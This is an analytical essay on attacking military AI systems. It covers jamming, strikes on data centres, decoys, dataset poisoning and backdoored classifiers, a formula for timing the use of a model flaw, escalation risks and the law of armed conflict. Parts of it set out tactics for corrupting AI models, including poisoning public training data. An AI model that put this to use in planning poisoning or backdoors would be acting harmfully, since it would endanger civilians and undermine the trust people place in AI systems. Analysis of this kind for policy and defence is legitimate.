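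Jamming is a good choice when the enemy's AI depends on a live link. It has little effect on a drone that carries its own model, and Kunertova notes that it is useful only against autonomous platforms that communicate with one another. Microwaves and lasers can damage the electronics of such drones at a low cost per shot, but they need a lot of power and have a short range. Rain and fog also weaken lasers.

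A data centre's cooling system may be an easier target than its computers. An expert quoted by Kahn pointed out that knocking out some of the chillers can take a whole site offline. Damaged chillers would probably be quicker to repair than a burnt-out server hall, so this target suits an attacker who wants a short interruption at a particular moment.

Combining these methods can also make each one easier to carry out. If an attacker jams the satellite link that carries radar images, a headquarters has only photographs, so a decoy only has to look right in those. Conti similarly suggests pairing poisoned data with camouflage and decoys. But when methods are combined, the attacker will find it harder to learn which one worked.

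### When to hold an attack back

An attacker with a flaw it can exploit has to choose between using it now and saving it for a bigger battle. Let *v* be the gain from using it now and *V* the gain from using it in the bigger battle. Let *s* be the chance that an unused flaw would last until then, and *d* the chance that using it now leads the victim to repair it. Holding back is worth *sV*. Using it now is worth *v* + (1 − *d*)*sV*, because the flaw may still be there later. Using it now is therefore better when

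*v* > *dsV*.

Suppose *V* is 100 and *d* is 50%. If the victim has a 10% chance of removing the flaw each month and the big battle is a year away, *s* is 0.9¹², or 28%, and any gain above 14 justifies exploiting the flaw now. If *s* is 90%, the gain has to exceed 45. The attacker therefore has more reason to strike early if the victim retrains its model often than if it neglects it.

Some attacks, such as Russia's drone decoys, have a low *d* because knowing about them doesn't help the victim much. A painted pattern has a high *d*, since staff can retrain the classifier once they find a truck it missed. Attacks on data centres fall in between. The UAE is considering putting its data centres underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, but that would take years.

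An attacker who can quickly find another flaw also has less reason to save the current one. The Go adversaries kept finding new ways to beat KataGo because they could keep playing against the repaired program. A spy who copied a model once and then lost access can't search the repaired version for new flaws, and so should save the known flaw for a single important purpose.

An attacker who waits also never finds out whether the flaw works. The attacker could first test it on something unimportant, where the victim would take the failure for an ordinary mistake. This gives up a little secrecy to gain some confidence, which seems worth doing before risking many lives on the result. Without such a test, a commander should plan to win even if the enemy's AI works perfectly.

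The best time to exploit a flaw depends on how fast the victim can respond. If the victim's staff need two weeks to notice the problem, collect examples and retrain the system, the attacker gets about two weeks of benefit no matter when the attack begins. It therefore makes sense to begin just before an offensive, since those two weeks would be wasted in a quiet month.

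## Escalation, law and harm to civilians

A commander who corrupts an enemy's AI just before an offensive gives the enemy a reason to expect one. If the enemy notices in time, it may defend itself better. But leaders who can no longer tell what is happening on the battlefield during a crisis may wrongly assume that an attack has begun and strike first.

### How interference could make a war worse

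Suppose an attacker would blind a country's warning system before 90% of surprise attacks, and the system also goes dark on 3% of other days because of faults, storms or enemy probing. If *a* is the chance of an attack on a given day before anything goes wrong, then

chance of an attack, given an outage = 0.9*a* / [0.9*a* + 0.03(1 − *a*)].

This comes to 0.3% in a quiet year, with *a* at 0.01%, and 23% in a crisis, with *a* at 1%. Leaders would be right to worry far more about an outage in a crisis, but if they treated each one as an attack, they would still be wrong about three times in four.

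A deceived system may also recommend a strike. If fake launchers seem to be preparing to fire, planning software may rank an immediate attack on them first. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that errors in decision support can cause unintended escalation even when a human is formally in control. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve many more missiles. Few countries would want to convince a nuclear-armed enemy that missiles are on the way, so the greater danger may come from deceptions with smaller aims. A faked fleet movement meant to draw off a few ships could look like the start of an invasion.

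Staff may also mistake an ordinary fault for sabotage. If snow or smoke suddenly causes a classifier to fail, nervous commanders could suspect an enemy who had nothing to do with it. Kunertova notes that complex AI systems will have accidents, which makes foreign interference hard to tell from failure. At Natanz, operators mistook sabotage for ordinary faults, which probably helped prevent escalation.

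### The workshop's ranking of responses

Participants at the Atlantic Council's workshop in Washington considered a scenario in which AI-enabled drones launch a fast, lethal attack on the Baltic region. They compared seven possible responses by how much each might escalate the conflict.

| Response | Participants' view |
| --- | --- |
| Diplomatic action, electronic warfare | First choice, often together |
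| Conventional strikes, cyber operations, lasers and microwaves | Second choice |
| Economic sanctions | Useful over the medium term, not at once |
| A nuclear explosion designed to destroy electronics | Least likely and most escalatory; unacceptable over NATO territory |

The participants concluded that using AI does not in itself escalate a conflict, and that the choice of target, the physical damage and the casualties matter more. They thought nearby enemy troops were more escalatory than an AI-powered swarm. This is consistent with earlier research that Kunertova cites, which found that attacks on large drones were less likely to lead to escalation than attacks on crewed aircraft.

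The ranking seems to mix what participants preferred with what they considered dangerous. It placed cyber operations beside missile strikes, although Kunertova also cites evidence that cyberattacks can calm a crisis. The AI in the scenario belonged to the attacker, so the exercise doesn't show how a country would react to losing its own AI. Jamming is a mild response when the target is a drone swarm, but not when it is the sensors that warn of a nuclear attack.

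The finding about physical effects is still plausible for deliberate retaliation, where leaders know what has happened and choose a response. But a blinded side has to react to damage it expects and can't yet see. Kunertova accepts that the speed and opacity of AI raise the risk of this kind of inadvertent escalation. She recommends that NATO agree on what would trigger a response and delegate authority in advance for when time is short. Delegation would prevent paralysis, but it would also remove from the decision some of the people who might have recognised a false alarm.

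### Deception, warning and the first strike

In a 2018 RAND paper, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, Geist and Lohn warned that states might adopt AI before it was mature or that an adversary might subvert it. They also thought that AI might eventually make fewer errors than people do and so make nuclear war less likely. Geist has since given more attention to deception. In *Military Deception* (2019), a commentary for War on the Rocks, he and Marjory Blumenthal ask in their title whether deception might be AI's "killer app". They open with the film *WarGames*, in which a computer fills the screens of a US warning centre with phantom Soviet missiles. Geist's *Deterrence under Uncertainty* discusses "fog-of-war machines" and a world in which deception dominates, and ends with a case for tempered optimism.

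Doubt about its own AI gives an attacker a strong reason not to attempt a disarming first strike, which is grounds for some optimism. Such a strike has to destroy nearly every weapon the victim could fire back. If the victim has 20 launchers and the attacker's AI gives a 95% chance of finding and destroying each one, independently, the chance of destroying all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If the attacker thinks there is a 30% chance that decoys or poisoning have cut the 95% to 60%, the chance of destroying all 20 drops to 25%, and the expected number of surviving launchers rises from one to about three. If the launchers are nuclear, two more survivors could mean two more cities destroyed in retaliation.

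But this restraint works only if the attacker knows it may be wrong. A perfectly hidden backdoor leaves the attacker as confident as before, and so more likely to start a war it can't win. A country that wants to deter a first strike should therefore let its rival know it has good decoys, without revealing which launchers are real.

Doubt about a warning system has less predictable effects. A leader might wait for confirmation from a second source or, fearing that the system would miss a real attack, put missiles on higher alert or let junior commanders launch them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that the risks of AI may make decision-makers more careful about using algorithms for early warning and strikes, but cautions that the evidence is still nascent. Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* lists better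 early warning as a possible stabilising effect of AI and less direct human involvement as a possible destabilising one. An adversary who corrupted the warning data would remove the benefit of better warning without reducing the risk from less human involvement.

Deception can also weaken deterrence more slowly. In August 2026 Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, warned that simple AI tools are eroding leaders' confidence in digital information, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*. Bradley argued that this affects the country's ability to "generate that unity of effort" needed to deter or defend against an attack. If a government can't convince its allies that an invasion force is gathering, the invader can expect a late and divided response. The headline's claim that a large conflict has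 become more likely doesn't appear in Bradley's quoted remarks. His warning is also one commander's judgment, and it concerns deepfakes and false intelligence more than attacks on classifiers, though he also said the Pentagon is working to protect its datasets against AI agents that could alter them.

### Ruses and perfidy

The law of armed conflict allows ruses, which mislead an enemy without abusing the protection that the law gives to certain people and objects. Examples include camouflage, decoys and false radio messages. Perfidy means leading an enemy to believe that the law obliges it to protect someone, while intending to betray that belief. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy through perfidy, for example by pretending to surrender and then opening fire. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts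 many of its rules as customary law.

Most of the deceptions that armies use against AI, such as decoys and fake radio traffic, are ruses. The difficult cases depend on which label the deceived classifier gives. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (Kwik, 2024), published in the International Review of the Red Cross, considers soldiers who wear a pattern that makes a system classify them as Red Cross staff. Jonathan Kwik, a legal researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, tends to think that this is not perfidy if only software is involved, because the rule is about deceiving people and a machine merely carries out its programming. The case for perfidy is stronger if a human operator cancels a strike because the screen shows protected staff, and stronger still if the soldiers chose the pattern to produce that particular label rather than any label other than "soldier".

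Kwik's preliminary view has the awkward result that the same trick would be perfidy against a supervised weapon but a lawful ruse against an unsupervised one. The separate ban on misusing the red cross emblem might not cover such tricks, since the pattern need not look like a cross to people. If they became common, armies would stop trusting the label "ambulance", and the crews of real ambulances would suffer.

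Kwik also considers a pattern that makes a system detect dozens of nonexistent civilians on the roof of a military compound, so that it calls off a strike. Using real civilians to prevent a strike is human shielding, which is illegal. Kwik's first instinct is that using imaginary ones isn't human shielding, because nobody is in danger, though he thinks reasonable people could disagree.

### When a countermeasure is an attack

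The strictest duties to protect civilians apply only to attacks, so it matters whether a countermeasure counts as one. The protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary. A sticker, a poisoned image and the code in a cyberattack aren't violent in themselves, but lawyers increasingly judge cyberattacks by whether they have violent effects. Kwik applies the same reasoning to attacks on AI and asks what the person responsible intended or could reasonably foresee.

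| Aim of the deception | Is it an attack, in Kwik's view? |
| --- | --- |
| Make the system fire at its own side | Yes |
| Make it fire at civilians | Yes, and an unlawful one |
| Make it fire at things that aren't targets, whatever they are | Yes, if harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| Make it miss real targets | Normally no |
| Make it less accurate in general | Yes, if harm is reasonably foreseeable |

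If deceiving an AI system counts as an attack, the deceiver has to check that whatever the system will fire at is a lawful target. They also have to call off the deception if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military gain, and take all feasible steps to reduce that harm, for instance by triggering a backdoor only when few civilians are nearby. If the deception isn't an attack, they still have to take constant care to spare civilians, but they don't have to weigh the expected harm against the military gain.

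Poisoning a dataset is less likely to count as an attack than painting a pattern. If someone poisons the data so that a model is slightly too likely to fire, and does so a month before the model's owner decides where to use it, they can't predict who will be in front of it. A backdoor is the most likely of the three to count as an attack, because the attacker controls when and how the system fails.

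Other lawyers use different tests for when responsibility shifts to whoever interferes with a weapon. Under the Oslo Manual, a 2020 statement of the law by a group of experts, it shifts to a hacker who intends the weapon to strike indiscriminately, but apparently not to one who merely foresees that it will. William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, argues in the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026) that a state which takes full control of a missile and uses it to do harm has probably become the attacker. He finds it hard to describe a state as the attacker if it only deflects the missile without choosing a new target, and he expects many cases in between to be difficult.

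Kwik's broader rule protects civilians better, since the owner of a system often can't detect a computed pattern before it takes effect. But the rule may also reward ignorance, because a force that knows little about the model it is disrupting can foresee less, and so may owe civilians less. The word "reasonably" limits this only if courts expect armies to find out what their deceptions are likely to do.

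### A hidden tank and a painted bus

Painting a pattern on a tank to make a classifier miss it is much like covering the tank with a camouflage net. By Kwik's analysis, this is normally neither an attack nor perfidy. A broader reading of "attack" would include it if it seriously damaged the enemy's military capacity, but the tank crew would have little trouble meeting the extra duties that apply to attacks, because a system that fires less often usually endangers fewer civilians.

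Someone who paints a civilian bus so that the enemy's classifier labels it a tank is directing an attack at civilians if they intend the enemy to destroy the bus. Their motive might be to turn the public against the enemy's AI. This can be a war crime, and it is still an attack if the missile misses or the classifier isn't fooled, because a failed attempt to cause violence counts as an attack.

The purpose and surroundings of a painted pattern matter as much as the pattern itself. An army that put the same pattern on an empty bus in a desert to make the enemy waste missiles would be using an ordinary decoy. If it parked the bus beside a market, it could foresee that a missile aimed at the decoy would kill shoppers, and it would have to weigh their deaths as if it had fired the missile itself. Older decoys raise the same problem, since a wooden launcher next to a school also draws fire towards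 the children.

The bus example is hypothetical for now, at least from high altitude, because no published test has shown a painted pattern working at that distance. A backdoor or an attack on a low-flying drone would be a more realistic way to cause the same error.

### Who is responsible when a deceived system kills civilians

Suppose an enemy plants a backdoor, the classifier labels a full bus as a tank, an analyst approves the strike after a quick look, and 30 people die. The enemy is responsible for the deaths if it intended or could foresee them. The enemy's violations don't release the force that fired the missile from its own legal duties. Kwik would hold that force responsible for failing to guard against deceptions it could have foreseen and identified. It would be more at fault if it had trained the model on unchecked public data than if a skilled spy had got past reasonable security.

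The analyst's share of the blame depends on what a careful look would have shown. If the image plainly showed a bus, a feasible check would have prevented the strike. If the analyst saw only an icon and had 20 seconds, more of the blame belongs to the commanders who set up the process. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs), Elke Schwarz insists that responsibility in war remains human. This rules out blaming the software but doesn't settle how to divide the blame among the people involved.

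Criminal guilt is harder to establish than a state's responsibility, because prosecutors generally have to prove what a person knew or intended. Boothby asks whether criminal law can sensibly apply if one side's AI chose the target and the other side's defensive AI diverted the weapon onto civilians. Kwik suggests inferring intent from how the deception worked. A backdoor triggered only by school buses would leave little doubt about intent, but a general loss of accuracy would be much weaker evidence.

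The force that fired would hold most of the evidence, and it has an interest in claiming that someone deceived it. The enemy can remove a painted pattern within minutes. Records of the training data, the model version and the sensor images therefore matter in court as well as for repairing the system. Conti, whose Lieber Institute article proposed secretly poisoning rivals' data, writes that if a corrupted system kills civilians, its owner may blame the United States, particularly if it finds signs of tampering. Nothing suggests that anyone deceived the US military at Minab, so it couldn't use deception as a defence.

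### Data that armies share with civilians

Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue in *The Data Is the Target* that the spread of AI analysis encourages armed forces to corrupt data as a military strategy, which could have profound consequences for civilians who also use data. They note that by November even Iran had reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target US bases.

The danger arises because the two groups share so much data. Privacy International's *How Data Drives the Militarisation of Tech* describes how the US military bought location data from brokers who had collected it through consumer apps, including a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. An army that expected its enemy to buy such data could add thousands of fake phones to it to make an empty valley look busy. An aid agency using the same data to estimate where refugees had gone might then send food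 to the valley, and a city using it might plan roads or ambulance stations for people who don't exist.

People harmed by poisoned data might never learn why. INSS, an Israeli security research institute, points out that propaganda has to reach its audience directly, whereas poisoned data reach people through search results and software that have already absorbed the data. Conti's advice to design triggers that work only in clearly military situations would reduce the harm, but it suits a backdoor in an image classifier better than false records in a shared dataset, which mislead everyone who uses them.

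Civilian and military users also share computers. Banks and delivery services across the Gulf failed after Iran hit Amazon's data centres. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) accepts that some data centres can be lawful targets, but says the public record doesn't establish that Iran's strikes were lawful. Russia and Ukraine have also attacked data centres, and *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines the legal questions this raises. *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) argues that a defender's peacetime decisions about where to put data centres and how to protect them may determine the risk to civilians in war.

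The law protects a data centre more clearly than the data inside it. A civilian data centre is a civilian object, which an army may not attack unless it has become a military target. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a 2017 study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of its experts did not consider data an "object". On that view, corrupting civilian records in wartime is an attack only if it has physical consequences or stops something from working. A minority would protect data that civilians depend on, such as medical or social security records. Under either view, few false entries in a location dataset would count as an attack.

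### Poisoning public data in peacetime

Conti acknowledges that the law of armed conflict mostly doesn't apply before a war, but he recommends following its principles anyway as a matter of policy. The UN Charter forbids the use of force in peacetime, but false text or images on a website would hardly amount to force unless they led fairly directly to death or destruction. Boothby argues that non-forceful steps to stop another state from using its AI weapons are not in themselves a use of force, but his example assumes no adverse consequences for third countries. Anyone who poisons public data would struggle to meet that condition, because developers worldwide may train on it.

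States may not coerce one another in matters that each has the right to decide for itself, such as elections or defence policy. This rule does not easily cover a secret attempt to make a rival's classifier less accurate, because it is hard to coerce a government that doesn't know anything has happened. Some states, including France, hold that a cyber operation can also violate another country's sovereignty without coercion. Britain does not accept this as a separate rule. Even on the French view, publishing false material on one's own website is much harder to call a violation than breaking into someone else's database.

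No clear international rule seems to forbid poisoning public data in peacetime, although a particular operation could be illegal if it involved hacking or fraud, or because of the damage it caused. US law also forbids covert action intended to influence American politics, public opinion or media. This leaves a large gap because the ban depends on intent. American companies could collect text planted to poison a Chinese model and train their own models on it, even if the US government didn't intend that.
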